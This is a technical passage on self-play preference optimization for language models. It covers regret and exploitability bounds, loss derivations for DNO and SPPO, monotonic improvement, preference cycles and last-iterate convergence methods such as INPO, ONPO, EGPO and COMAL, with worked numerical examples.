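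- When the team flipped some judgements at random, SPO did about as well on some tasks and noticeably worse on others. A reward model averages out some of this noise, and SPO has nothing that does the same.
- One task asked for as much reward as possible, but capped the reward earned in the last quarter of each attempt. SPO consistently learned to collect its reward early, while the reward-model policy often failed to.

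The result on noise matters for language models because human labelers often disagree. Methods that use a trained preference model as the judge average out some of this noise.

### Why the average policy approaches the equilibrium

The theory behind SPO rests on the idea of regret, which measures how much better one fixed policy would have done in hindsight. In round t, the policy π_t plays against itself and wins half the time. Over T rounds, its regret is

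Reg_T = max_π Σ_t P(π ≻ π_t) − T/2.

Now define the average policy π̄, which picks one of the T policies at random for each prompt and answers with it. The win rate of any π against π̄ is the average of its win rates against π₁, …, π_T. Dividing the regret by T therefore gives

Reg_T / T = max_π P(π ≻ π̄) − ½.

The right-hand side is the exploitability of π̄. If the regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the exploitability shrinks towards zero and the average policy approaches the equilibrium. This holds for any update rule whose regret grows that slowly, and it does not require preferences to come from scores.

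The individual policies may stay far from the equilibrium. Suppose that, over nine rounds of the three-response game, a policy always answers A in three of them, B in two and C in four. An opponent who knows the current policy can win at least 70% of comparisons in every round. But the average policy gives A, B and C with probabilities 3/9, 2/9 and 4/9, which is the equilibrium.

Swamy and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a simulated four-legged robot with a judge that preferred whichever end position was a little further around a circle. No position was best, because another always lay ahead of it. The robot's end position kept moving around the circle during training. The policies from different points in training together covered all directions, as the equilibrium requires, but a single policy did not.

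Soft policy iteration does have low regret, and a short proof shows what the regret depends on. Fix a prompt and any policy π to compare against. Multiplying out all T updates and taking logarithms gives

log( π_{T+1}(y) / π₁(y) ) = Σ_t r_t(y)/η − Σ_t log Z_t.

Average both sides over responses y drawn from π. The left side becomes KL(π ‖ π₁) − KL(π ‖ π_{T+1}), which is at most KL(π ‖ π₁). On the right, Z_t is the average of exp(r_t/η) under π_t. The rewards lie between 0 and 1 and average one half, so a standard inequality, Hoeffding's lemma, gives log Z_t ≤ 1/(2η) + 1/(8η²). Combining the two and multiplying by η yields

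Σ_t P(π ≻ π_t) − T/2 ≤ η KL(π ‖ π₁) + T/(8η).

The first term on the right is the cost of moving slowly, and the second is the cost of steps that are too large. If the first policy is uniform over the set Y of possible responses, the KL divergence is at most ln |Y|. The best choice of η then gives

exploitability of π̄ ≤ √( ln |Y| / (2T) ).

### How many rounds would the guarantee need?

The bound depends only on the logarithm of the number of possible responses, but that number is so large that the guarantee still takes many rounds. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words, each counted as one token, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens. The natural logarithm of this number is about 1,151. To guarantee an exploitability of 0.05, meaning that no policy wins more than 55% of comparisons, T has to be about 1,151 / (2 × 0.05²), or 230,000 rounds.

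Wu and colleagues ran three rounds. Rosset and colleagues ran three in their main experiments and six with a larger dataset. For six rounds, the bound on exploitability is 9.8, which is uninformative because exploitability can never exceed 0.5.

Other bounds from Swamy and colleagues do not help. For a policy that chooses one action at a time, as a language model chooses tokens, their bound would require about 180 million rounds to reach the same exploitability. They also prove a faster rate, roughly 1/T instead of 1/√T, when one policy clearly beats all the others. However, that bound is proportional to the number of policies, which makes it useless when the choices are 10⁵⁰⁰ texts.

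Real training starts from a pretrained model, not from random text. The proof covers this case, since it holds for any first policy. The bound for a particular counter-policy π becomes

P(π ≻ π̄) ≤ ½ + √( KL(π ‖ π₁) / (2T) ),

if η suits that divergence. What matters is now how far π is from the starting model. Consider a counter-policy that always gives one response, which the starting model would write about once in 22,000 attempts. Its KL divergence from the starting model is about 10, so 2,000 rounds are enough to hold it to 55%.

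This is a large improvement, but only against opponents that resemble the starting model. A pretrained model gives most strings of words a far lower probability than a uniform policy would, so the worst case over all texts is worse than before. Wu and colleagues state their theorem as a rate of 1/√T, with a constant that depends on the least likely response, and they acknowledge that this constant is large. With only three rounds, the improved bound still gives no guarantee against any counter-policy whose KL divergence from the starting model exceeds 1.5.

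The guarantee is for the average policy. Deploying it would require keeping every version of the model and picking one at random for each prompt, which Rosset and colleagues call unrealistic. In practice, developers deploy the last version or the one that does best on held-out prompts, and the regret argument covers neither. An exact update does at least produce a policy that beats the previous one, and some other methods make the last policy itself converge.

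### Turning the update into a loss

Soft policy iteration specifies the next policy, but a language model cannot simply be set to given probabilities. Training has to move its weights towards the target. In logarithms, the target is

log( π_{t+1}(y | x) / π_t(y | x) ) = r_t(x, y)/η − log Z_t(x).

The two models supply the probabilities on the left, and the judge's comparisons supply an estimate of r_t. As in the derivation of DPO, the obstacle is Z_t(x). Reinforcement learning can approach the target without computing Z_t(x), but it has to keep sampling new responses as the policy changes. Rosset and colleagues argue that this has made such methods hard to scale. DNO and SPPO instead use losses that work on a fixed batch of responses.

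DNO removes Z_t as DPO does, by looking at two responses at a time. For responses y₁ and y₂ to the same prompt, let

d_π = η log( π(y₁ | x) / π_t(y₁ | x) ) − η log( π(y₂ | x) / π_t(y₂ | x) )

and let d\* = r_t(x, y₁) − r_t(x, y₂). Subtracting the target equation for y₂ from the one for y₁ cancels Z_t, so the exact update satisfies d_π = d\*. The DNO loss measures how far the policy is from this:

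L_DNO = −σ(d\*) log σ(d_π) − σ(−d\*) log σ(−d_π).

For each pair, the loss is smallest when d_π equals d\*. If it reaches this minimum on every pair of possible responses, the policy is exactly the soft policy iteration target. The pairs need not come from the current policy, so DNO can also use a teacher's answers. The DPO loss has the same form with σ(d\*) replaced by 1, so it keeps decreasing as the gap d_π between the two responses grows. Rosset and colleagues still used the DPO loss in their experiments, on pairs with a clear winner, because they had no accurate values of r_t.

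SPPO treats each response separately and replaces log Z_t with a constant, 1/(2η). This gives a squared loss:

L_SPPO = [ log( π(y | x) / π_t(y | x) ) − ( r_t(x, y) − ½ )/η ]².

Training should make a response more likely if it wins more than half the time, less likely if it wins less than half, and just as likely as before if it wins exactly half.

### The two losses on one pair

Suppose y₁ wins 70% of comparisons with the policy's own responses, y₂ wins 40%, and η = 0.1. The DNO loss is lowest when the log-probability of y₁ rises by 3 relative to that of y₂. The SPPO loss is lowest when the log-probability of y₁ rises by 2 and that of y₂ falls by 1, which gives the same gap of 3. The table shows the losses for four possible outcomes of training, with DPO (β = 0.1) for comparison. The SPPO column shows the sum of the losses for the two responses.

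| Change in log-probability of y₁ | Change in log-probability of y₂ | DNO loss | SPPO loss | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 5 | 0.693 |
| +2 | −1 | 0.682 | 0 | 0.554 |
| −1 | −4 | 0.682 | 18 | 0.554 |
| +5 | −4 | 0.724 | 18 | 0.341 |

In the third row, the better response has become less likely, but the DNO loss is at its minimum because the gap is right. SPPO penalizes this outcome heavily. Wu and colleagues consider this its main advantage, and cite Pal and colleagues (2024), who found that DPO can lower the probability of the losing response while hardly changing that of the winner. With enough pairs per prompt, the problem would disappear, because the correct gaps between all responses determine the correct probabilities once these must add up to one. With one pair per prompt, the DNO loss doesn't determine how likely the two responses are overall. In the last row,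 the gap has grown to 9. Both DNO and SPPO penalize the overshoot, whereas the DPO loss is lowest in this row.

SPPO's advantage depends on how closely the constant approximates log Z_t. The bounds in the regret proof show that log Z_t is never below 1/(2η) and exceeds it by at most 1/(8η²). When η is 1 or more, the error is at most 0.125. But Wu and colleagues trained with a multiplier of 1,000, which is η = 0.001 in the notation used here and makes the constant 500. In their appendix, they work out two extreme cases with very many responses. log Z_t is about 500 if every comparison is a coin flip, but about 993 if the responses have a strict order from best to worst.

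The difference can change the direction of the update. With a strict order, the exact update would lower the probability of every response that wins less than about 99% of the time, including y₁ in the example, while SPPO raises the probability of every response that wins more than 50% of the time. Wu and colleagues chose 50% partly because irregular human preferences had motivated their work. They also argue that the constant does not need to be exact, because it works like a baseline in policy-gradient training, a number subtracted from every reward to reduce noise. That argument holds on average at the start of a round if the responses are a random sample from the policy, but it holds less well for their experiments, which trained only on the best and worst of five responses.

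At this setting, the targets are also unreachable. SPPO's target for y₁ is a rise of 200 in log-probability, but no log-probability can exceed zero, so a response that starts at −150 can gain at most 150. The learning rate and the number of training steps therefore largely determine how far the policy moves, and the loss mainly sets a direction and a relative weight for each response. The regret bound gives no useful guarantee here either, because its second term adds 1/(8η) to the bound on exploitability, which is 125 when η = 0.001, however many rounds the training runs.

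## Does each round of training improve the model?

The regret bound covers the average of all policies, but developers deploy a single one. Rosset and colleagues therefore add a guarantee about single rounds. If a round carries out soft policy iteration exactly, the new policy beats the old one:

P(π_{t+1} ≻ π_t) ≥ ½ + η KL(π_{t+1} ‖ π_t).

They call this monotonic improvement and write in their abstract that it helps a model surpass a strong teacher such as GPT-4. The inequality holds whether preferences are cyclic or come from scores.

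### Why the new policy wins

The exact update chooses the policy π that maximizes the penalized win rate P(π ≻ π_t) − η KL(π ‖ π_t). The old policy π_t is one of the candidates, and it scores exactly ½ because its win rate against itself is ½ and its KL penalty is zero. The new policy π_{t+1} must score at least as high, so P(π_{t+1} ≻ π_t) ≥ ½ + η KL(π_{t+1} ‖ π_t).

The actual gain is larger than this minimum. Solving the update formula for the reward gives, for a fixed prompt,

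r_t(y) = η log( π_{t+1}(y) / π_t(y) ) + η log Z_t.

Averaging both sides over responses from the new policy gives P(π_{t+1} ≻ π_t) = η KL(π_{t+1} ‖ π_t) + η log Z_t. Averaging over responses from the old policy gives ½ = −η KL(π_t ‖ π_{t+1}) + η log Z_t. Subtracting the second equation from the first removes Z_t:

P(π_{t+1} ≻ π_t) = ½ + η [ KL(π_{t+1} ‖ π_t) + KL(π_t ‖ π_{t+1}) ].

The gain is therefore η times the sum of the divergences in both directions. For small steps the two divergences are nearly equal, so the true gain is about twice the guaranteed gain and close to the variance of the self-play reward divided by η. The gain is large when the policy's responses vary widely in how often they win, and zero when they all win equally often.

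A policy that has stopped improving may still be far from the equilibrium. In the three-response game, a policy that always answers A has no other response to shift probability to, so the exact update leaves it unchanged even though C beats it 70% of the time.

### What the inequality covers

The inequality concerns the policy's win rate against the previous policy, as scored by the judge and averaged over the training prompts. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), who independently re-implemented DNO in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, point out that this does not imply that benchmark scores will rise or that the student will surpass its teacher. Benchmarks use different prompts, a fixed opponent and often a different judge. In Rosset and colleagues' largest run, for example, the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate fell from 10.8% to 9.0% after the first round. The inequality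 does not include the teacher, so it cannot explain why a student would overtake its teacher.

Rosset and colleagues also say that the size of the improvement can be computed, since anyone with both models can estimate the KL divergence between them. But the formula is valid only for the exact update. A network ruined by a bad learning rate also has a large KL divergence from its predecessor, so the formula would wrongly indicate a large improvement.

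### Going around a cycle

Beating the last policy can be weak evidence of improvement, as in the three-response game where A usually beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The rows below show the results of exact updates with η = 0.1, starting from an even mixture.

| Policy | A | B | C | Wins against previous policy | Wins against start | Best counter-response wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | – | 50.0% | 56.7% (A) |
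| Round 1 | 57.6% | 21.2% | 21.2% | 52.4% | 52.4% | 55.2% (C) |
| Round 2 | 69.0% | 3.1% | 27.9% | 53.8% | 53.6% | 62.9% (C) |
| Round 3 | 30.7% | 0.3% | 69.0% | 57.5% | 49.7% | 58.4% (B) |
| Round 4 | 5.8% | 0.5% | 93.7% | 54.9% | 47.2% | 75.8% (B) |

In round 1, the divergences are 0.123 from new to old and 0.120 from old to new. Their sum times 0.1 is 0.024, which matches the win rate of 52.4%, 2.4 points above 50%. The inequality alone would guarantee only 51.2%.

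Every policy in the table beats the one before it, as the theory requires. But the policy after round 2 is easier to exploit than the starting policy, because it answers A so often that an opponent can win 62.9% of comparisons by always answering C. Round 3 shifts the policy towards C, and it then loses narrowly to the even mixture that training started from. After round 4 the policy answers C almost every time, and an opponent that always answers B wins three comparisons out of four.

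This problem is familiar from games. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) points out that self-play relies on the assumption that a player who beats the latest version also beats all earlier ones. Where this assumption fails, a series of local improvements can add up to no overall improvement. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) likewise warns that agents may forget how to play well against their own earlier versions.

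According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), self-play provably converges to a Nash equilibrium in zero-sum games with perfect information, where the players see each other's moves, but in other games it can cycle and produce policies that are easy to exploit. Chess has perfect information, but the preference game is more like rock-paper-scissors, since neither policy sees the other's answer before writing its own.

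One remedy in games is fictitious self-play, which trains against an even mixture of all previous policies. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* notes that the agent then spends many games on opponents too weak to teach it much. Rosset and colleagues take a milder approach, mixing some training pairs from earlier rounds into each new round so that the policy does not return to earlier bad behavior. Reusing these pairs adds no new comparisons with earlier policies, however, so the inequality still concerns only the latest policy.

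### When preferences come from scores

Under the Bradley–Terry model, each exact round does make real progress. Let s(y) be the score of a response. Its self-play reward is the average of σ( s(y) − s(y′) ) over the policy's own responses y′, which increases with s(y). The update multiplies the probability of y by w(y) = exp( r_t(y)/η ) / Z_t, which therefore also increases with the score. Since the average of w under the old policy is one, the change in the expected score is

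E[ s(y) under π_{t+1} ] − E[ s(y) under π_t ] = ½ E[ ( w(y) − w(y′) ) ( s(y) − s(y′) ) ],

where y and y′ on the right are independent draws from π_t. The two factors always have the same sign, because the response with the higher score also has the larger multiplier. The expected score therefore rises in every round, unless all the policy's responses already have the same score.

The same proof works for any quantity that increases with the score, including a response's chance of beating a fixed opponent. Each exact round therefore raises or maintains the win rate against every earlier policy and against a fixed teacher, and it cannot increase exploitability. The model may still fail to overtake the teacher, because the update can only increase the probability of responses that the policy already generates.

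This progress depends on the exact update as well as on the scores. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls a game transitive if a policy that beats a second policy, which in turn beats a third, always beats the third as well. Bradley–Terry preferences do not guarantee this. Suppose nine responses have the scores 10, 20, and so on up to 90, so that the higher score almost always wins. Three policies each choose evenly among three responses:

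- the first among those with scores 20, 40 and 90
- the second among those with scores 10, 60 and 80
- the third among those with scores 30, 50 and 70.

The first policy beats the second in about 56% of comparisons, the second beats the third equally often, and the third beats the first. All three have an average score of 50. A method that accepted any policy that beat the previous one could cycle through these three forever, even though the responses themselves have a strict order.

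In *Back to Blackwell*, Zhang and Yu (2026) attribute preference cycles among responses to two causes, ranking inconsistently on a single criterion and merging several criteria into one measure. They find both when a language model judges with a rubric. In Rosset and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4-Turbo scored all six candidate responses to a prompt on a single scale, so the training pairs for that prompt could not form a cycle within a round. Cycles could still appear between rounds, though, because a response's score may depend on the other candidates.

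### How far training may miss the target

A trained network only approximates the exact update. Write π̂_{t+1} for the policy that training with the DNO loss actually finds. Theorem 1 in Rosset and colleagues' paper bounds its distance from the exact update π_{t+1}:

E[ TV(π̂_{t+1}, π_{t+1})² ] ≤ O( C_t R_max² log(|Π|/δ) / N ).

The total variation distance TV is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one policy into the other, so it lies between 0 and 1. The expectation is over prompts. N is the number of training pairs, |Π| is the number of policies the network can represent, and δ is the probability that the bound fails because of an unlucky sample. The O notation omits a constant factor.

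The theorem assumes realizability, meaning that some setting of the network's weights reproduces the exact update. Tsai and colleagues note that nothing guarantees this for a neural network. In their own runs, they trained only a small set of added weights and kept the original ones fixed, which further limits the policies the network can represent.

The second assumption, boundedness, is that no policy in the class changes the log-probability of any response by more than R_max. The exact update never changes it by more than 1/η, so R_max = 10 is large enough when η = 0.1. Rosset and colleagues argue that developers can measure and control these changes. Developers can do this for the responses they sample, but the assumption covers every possible response.

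The concentrability coefficient C_t measures how well the training pairs cover the responses that the exact and learned policies produce. It compares the learned policy's error on pairs drawn from those two policies with its error on the training pairs. Suppose the learned policy misjudges responses that contain computer code by a constant amount. If such responses make up 20% of what the two policies produce but only 1% of the training responses, C_t is about 16, and training needs about 16 times as many pairs to achieve the same bound.

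Rosset and colleagues conclude that training pairs should come from policies close to the exact update. The current policy is a convenient choice because one round of fine-tuning probably doesn't change the model much. They contrast this with fitting a Bradley–Terry reward model, where in theory the two responses should come from clearly different distributions.

The theorem gives a weak numerical guarantee. The first round of Rosset and colleagues' main experiment produced about 61,000 new pairs for a model with 7 billion parameters. If each parameter takes 16 bits, log |Π| is about 78 billion. Even with C_t = 1 and R_max = 10, the bound is then above 100 million, although the quantity it bounds cannot exceed one. Counting parameters exaggerates the difficulty, because fine-tuning explores only a small part of what the network could represent, but the theorem gives no way to measure that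 part. The theorem is more useful for showing that more pairs and better coverage reduce the error.

### When a learned policy inherits the gain

The learned policy's win rate against π_t is the average of the self-play reward over its responses. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so moving a given share of probability can change that average by at most the same amount. Therefore

P(π̂_{t+1} ≻ π_t) ≥ ½ + η [ KL(π_{t+1} ‖ π_t) + KL(π_t ‖ π_{t+1}) ] − E[ TV(π̂_{t+1}, π_{t+1}) ].

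The learned policy is certain to beat its predecessor if the exact gain exceeds the expected total variation error. In round 1 of the example the gain is 0.024, so training can misplace up to 2.4% of the probability without losing this guarantee. This condition is stricter than necessary when the rewards are close together. The rewards in that round differ by at most 0.1, so an error of up to 24% would still guarantee an improvement.

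The expected error is at most the square root of the bound in Theorem 1. This limit shrinks only as the inverse square root of the number of pairs, so guaranteeing improvement in a round with half the gain takes four times as many pairs. If the gains shrink as training goes on, the guarantee requires more and more pairs per round.

The version of DNO that Rosset and colleagues ran is further from the theory. Its DPO loss sets σ(d\*), the weight on the better response, to one, although σ(d\*) cannot exceed σ(1) ≈ 0.73. They justify this by multiplying the rewards and η by the same constant, which leaves the exact update unchanged and pushes the weight towards one. Because they train only on pairs with a clear winner, the constant need not be too large.

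The implied update can be extreme. If the rewards of two responses differ by 0.5, the constant has to be about 9.2 to raise the weight to 0.99. Rosset and colleagues mostly used 0.05 or 0.1 as the coefficient in the DPO loss, and 0.1 corresponds to an original η of about 0.011. The exact update would then multiply the ratio of the better response's probability to the worse one's by about 10²⁰. As with SPPO, training stops long before it reaches such a target.

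Tsai and colleagues add that a wide gap in a judge's ratings is not a measured gap in win rates, and that the policy samples its responses only once, at the start of a round, so the responses become less representative of the policy as it changes. They conclude that the guarantees do not carry over to practical DNO.

Developers can test for improvement directly by using the judge to compare the new policy's responses with the old policy's on prompts held out from training. It takes about 1,700 comparisons to put a gain of 2.4 percentage points two standard errors above a tie. Deploying the policy that does best on held-out prompts also protects against a bad final round, but which policy does best depends on the opponent used in the comparisons.

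### Is the guarantee exclusive to batched training?

Rosset and colleagues call the guarantee "exclusive" to batched on-policy updates. They argue that nobody has defined how to repeat the update with purely offline data, and that a single gradient step in purely on-policy training may not come close to the exact update.

The inequality does not support this claim, because its proof uses only the formula for the exact update, not how training approximates it. SPO has the same exact update, and so does SPPO, which Wu and colleagues also derive from multiplicative weights. *RSPO* (2025) describes DNO, SPO and SPPO as following the same algorithm. *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (2025) presents the same penalized objective as the general form of self-play. SPPO also trains in large batches, so the guarantee would not be exclusive to DNO even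 if it required them.

Purely on-policy training can improve monotonically too. A sufficiently small step along the exact gradient raises the win rate against the current policy whenever that gradient is not zero. The policy can also approach the exact update by taking many such steps against a frozen copy of itself. Rosset and colleagues themselves cite earlier reinforcement learning work by Kakade and Langford (2002) and by Schulman and colleagues (2015) that limits how far a policy moves in order to ensure monotonic improvement.

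Their objection to offline data is stronger, because the rewards are win rates against the current policy even if the response pairs come from elsewhere. After the first round, a fixed dataset no longer contains that policy's responses, so training requires sampling new ones or reweighting the old ones. Reweighting becomes unreliable as the policy moves away from the one that generated the data. A large batch helps in practice because the rewards stay fixed while the network takes many steps towards the same target.

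## Does training reach the equilibrium?

Even if every update is accurate, successive policies may move away from the equilibrium. The regret argument shows only that the average of the policies approaches it. Researchers have therefore looked for updates under which the last policy converges without averaging, a property called last-iterate convergence.

### Why not deploy the average?

Deploying the average means keeping every policy. Only one of them answers each prompt, so the average mainly requires more storage and memory. A model with 7 billion parameters needs about 14 GB at 16 bits per parameter. Three rounds would need 42 GB, which is manageable, and *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* argues that developers can deploy the average directly after so few rounds. But the regret bound guarantees little after three rounds, and 2,000 rounds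 would need 28 TB.

Averaging the networks' weights produces a single model, but its policy is not the average of the original policies. Munos and colleagues use weight averaging as an approximation in Nash-EMA, a method that trains against a moving average of past parameters.

### Why the last policy drifts away

Taking logarithms in the soft policy iteration update and averaging over responses from the equilibrium policy π\* shows how the distance to the equilibrium changes in one round:

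KL(π\* ‖ π_{t+1}) − KL(π\* ‖ π_t) = log Z_t − P(π\* ≻ π_t)/η.

The regret proof showed that log Z_t is at least 1/(2η). If the equilibrium uses every available response, each response wins half the time against it, so P(π\* ≻ π_t) is one half. The right-hand side is then never negative, and it is positive whenever the policy's responses have different rewards. In the worked cycle with η = 0.1, the divergence grew from 0.04 to about 1.1 in four rounds. A larger η slows this growth but does not stop it.

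Whether this problem occurs depends on the preferences. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the response with the highest score also has the highest self-play reward in every round. Its probability keeps growing relative to that of every other response, and the last policy converges without any change to the method.

### Playing near a fixed reference

One remedy is to solve the regularized game, whose penalty for leaving the reference policy pulls the players back from the edges. Nash-MD builds this pull into the opponent. In each round, it forms a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference policy,

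π′_t(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−τ/η) · π_ref(y)^(τ/η),

and then applies soft policy iteration to the mixture:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π′_t(y) · exp( P(y ≻ π′_t)/η ).

The symbol ∝ means that the probabilities must still be rescaled to add up to one. If the current policy answers A 90% of the time and the reference policy does so 50% of the time, a mixture with equal exponents answers A 75% of the time.

*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) compares the proved convergence rates of several methods. For Nash-MD with a fixed η, it gives an error of order (1 − τ/η)^T + 1/(ητ). The first term vanishes quickly, but the second remains however long training runs. Choosing η to suit the number of rounds, T, gives an error of about 1/T. Nobody can compute the mixture over all possible texts, so Munos and colleagues sample from an approximation. *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment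 via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* describes the guarantees for this approximation as unclear.

Online IPO needs no mixture. It comes from Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a loss that Azar and colleagues introduced in 2023 to find the best response to one fixed policy. The online version, by Calandriello and colleagues (2024), samples both responses from the current policy and minimizes the average of

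[ log( π(y_w)/π(y_l) ) − log( π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l) ) − 1/(2τ) ]².

This loss needs only one verdict per pair, not an estimated win rate. Suppose y beats y′ 70% of the time. The target for y relative to y′ is then +1/(2τ) in 70% of cases and −1/(2τ) in the rest, which averages 0.2/τ. A policy that fits these targets over many opponents y′ raises the log-probability of y, relative to the reference, in proportion to y's win rate against the policy, which is the condition for the regularized equilibrium.

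Because the data come from a policy that keeps changing, online IPO has to resample throughout training. Iterative Nash Policy Optimization, or INPO, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, instead trains on a fixed batch in each round. Its loss is the average of

[ log( π(y_w)/π(y_l) ) − (τ/η) log( π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l) ) − (1 − τ/η) log( π_t(y_w)/π_t(y_l) ) − 1/(2η) ]²

over pairs from π_t, and the exact minimum is

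π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−τ/η) · π_ref(y)^(τ/η) · exp( P(y ≻ π_t)/η ).

This is the Nash-MD update except that the opponent is the current policy. Setting τ to zero gives soft policy iteration.

Zhang and colleagues proved that INPO's last policy converges at a rate of about 1/T, assuming that no policy during training strays too far from the reference. Zhou and colleagues object that nobody has verified this assumption. *COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2026) avoids the assumption and shows that, if η is at least τ + 1/(2τ), each exact round multiplies a bound on the KL divergence from the regularized equilibrium by 1 − τ/(2η).

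Convergence is exponential, but it is slow when τ is small. With τ = 0.1 and the smallest permitted η, reducing the bound a hundredfold takes about 470 rounds. With τ = 0.01, it takes about 46,000. A smaller τ brings the regularized equilibrium closer to the original one, so greater accuracy requires more rounds.

### Looking one step ahead

The drift comes from responding to where the opponent is now, although the opponent is about to move too. Optimistic mirror descent tries to anticipate that move. *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* applies it to language models as Optimistic Nash Policy Optimization (ONPO). The method updates an auxiliary policy with the latest rewards, then applies the same rewards again as a prediction for the next round. The two steps combine into

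π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp( [ r_t(y) + ( r_t(y) − r_{t−1}(y) ) ]/η ).

The extra term extrapolates the latest change in a response's win rate. If the win rate fell from 0.60 to 0.55, the update uses 0.50. The response therefore stops gaining probability before the policy overshoots. Each round requires two training runs, but both use the same judged responses.

For the average policy, this improves the bound on exploitability from order 1/√T to order 1/T in the original game, without a reference policy. The last policy converges exponentially fast if the equilibrium is unique. The version of the ONPO paper published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2025 contains a theorem for this result, although Zhou and colleagues list ONPO as converging only on average. The theorem's assumption of a unique equilibrium is doubtful for text. If two responses differ by one comma and the judge treats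 them identically, an equilibrium that gives one of them positive probability can split that probability between the two in any proportion, so it is not unique.

The extragradient method in EGPO tests the move before making it. It first computes a trial policy π̃ with the INPO update. It then returns to π_t and takes the real step using win rates against the trial policy:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−τ/η) · π_ref(y)^(τ/η) · exp( P(y ≻ π̃)/η ).

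Zhou and colleagues prove that the error in the regularized game is of order (1 − τ/η)^T after T steps. To bring exploitability in the original game below ε, their method needs on the order of 1/ε steps, compared with about 1/ε² under the bound for INPO by Liu and colleagues. Random errors in the win rates do not change the speed of convergence, but they add an error that more training does not remove.

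In theory, each round of INPO and ONPO minimizes its loss completely, but real training takes a limited number of gradient steps, so errors build up from round to round. Zhou and colleagues show that EGPO's step is equivalent to a gradient step on a version of the online IPO loss, so EGPO doesn't need this inner minimization. The equivalence is exact for a policy stored as a table with a separate parameter for every response, but not for a neural network, which shares parameters among responses.

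### Moving the reference policy

Instead of shrinking τ, a developer can solve the regularized game, make the solution the new reference policy, and solve the game again. COMAL (Convergent Meta Alignment Algorithm) repeats this indefinitely. Liu and colleagues use INPO to solve each game, but other methods would also work.

The reason it converges is visible in the formula for the regularized equilibrium. When π_t is the reference, the solution π_{t+1} satisfies

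log( π_{t+1}(y)/π_t(y) ) = P(y ≻ π_{t+1})/τ − log Z.

This looks like soft policy iteration, except that the win rate is against the new policy instead of the old one. Averaging over responses from π\*, averaging again over responses from π_{t+1}, and subtracting gives

KL(π\* ‖ π_{t+1}) = KL(π\* ‖ π_t) − KL(π_{t+1} ‖ π_t) − [ P(π\* ≻ π_{t+1}) − ½ ]/τ.

The last term cannot increase the distance, because no policy beats π\*. Each game therefore brings the policy closer to the equilibrium for any τ. The table shows this for the cycle in which A usually beats B, B beats C and C beats A, with τ = 0.1. The equilibrium is 33.3% A, 22.2% B and 44.4% C.

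| Games solved | A | B | C | KL from equilibrium | Best counter-response wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.038 | 56.7% (A) |
| 1 | 39.2% | 22.5% | 38.3% | 0.0094 | 51.3% (A) |
| 2 | 36.3% | 19.8% | 43.9% | 0.0026 | 51.3% (C) |
| 3 | 33.3% | 20.8% | 45.9% | 0.0007 | 50.5% (B) |
| 4 | 32.5% | 22.1% | 45.4% | 0.0002 | 50.6% (B) |

The policy still circles, but now spirals inward. The KL divergence falls with every game, while exploitability can stay level or rise slightly during a single game.

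Liu and colleagues prove that the last policy converges to an equilibrium if some equilibrium gives positive probability to every response that the starting model could produce. This assumption is hard to satisfy with a language model, although they call it mild. Every possible response must win exactly half the time against such an equilibrium. This includes random strings of characters, because a language model gives them small but positive probabilities. The assumption also fails whenever there is a Condorcet winner, since the equilibrium then uses only that response. The decrease in KL divergence does not depend on the assumption.

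A second theorem allows approximate solutions if the error in game t is at most a small constant times 1/t⁴. For the cycle in the table, starting from an even mixture, the first game's error would have to be below about 10⁻²³. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so much cruder solutions may work in practice.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) developed the same idea independently in *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (MPO), where they call the reference policy a magnet. Their inner update is the INPO update with η + τ in place of η. If η is large enough, the error in each regularized game falls as (1 + τ/η)^(−T). Liu and colleagues say MPO's theory needs exact solutions, although Wang and colleagues refer to an extension for approximate ones.

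MPO's practical version departs from this theory in a more important way. To save memory, it uses one frozen model as both reference and opponent, and replaces it with the current policy at fixed intervals. The policy then trains against a stationary opponent. If it trains to convergence between replacements, it reaches

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( P(y ≻ π_ref)/τ ),

which is soft policy iteration with η = τ. In a preference cycle, this is the update that drifts away.

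The table compares the guarantees, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. T is the number of updates. The rates for average policies bound exploitability, and the other rates bound the distance from the equilibrium of the game in the second column.

| Method | Game solved | Policy that converges | Proved rate | Main assumptions | Judged data per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft policy iteration | Original | Average | 1/√T | Exact updates | Responses from the current policy |
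| Nash-MD | Regularized | Last | 1/T | Exact sampling from the mixture | Current policy against the mixture |
| Online IPO | Regularized | Solution of the loss | – | Loss fully minimized | Fresh pairs from the current policy |
| INPO | Regularized | Last | 1/T, or (1 − τ/(2η))^T | Bounded log-ratios for the first rate, large η for the second | Pairs from the current policy |
| ONPO | Original | Average and last | 1/T for the average, exponential for the last | Exact updates, unique equilibrium for the last policy | Pairs from the current policy, used twice |
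| EGPO | Regularized | Last | (1 − τ/η)^T | Tabular policy | Responses from the current and trial policies |
| MPO | Original | Last | (1 + τ/η)^(−T) within each game | Each game solved closely | Current policy against the reference |
| COMAL | Original | Last | Convergence without an overall rate | Equilibrium uses every response | Pairs from the current policy |

### Tests on a small game

Liu and colleagues ran the methods on a game with three responses whose exact equilibrium is known. The second response beats the first and the third beats the second, each with probability 0.9, and the first beats the third with probability 0.8. The equilibrium gives the three responses probabilities of 4/11, 3/11 and 4/11, and every method started from 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3.

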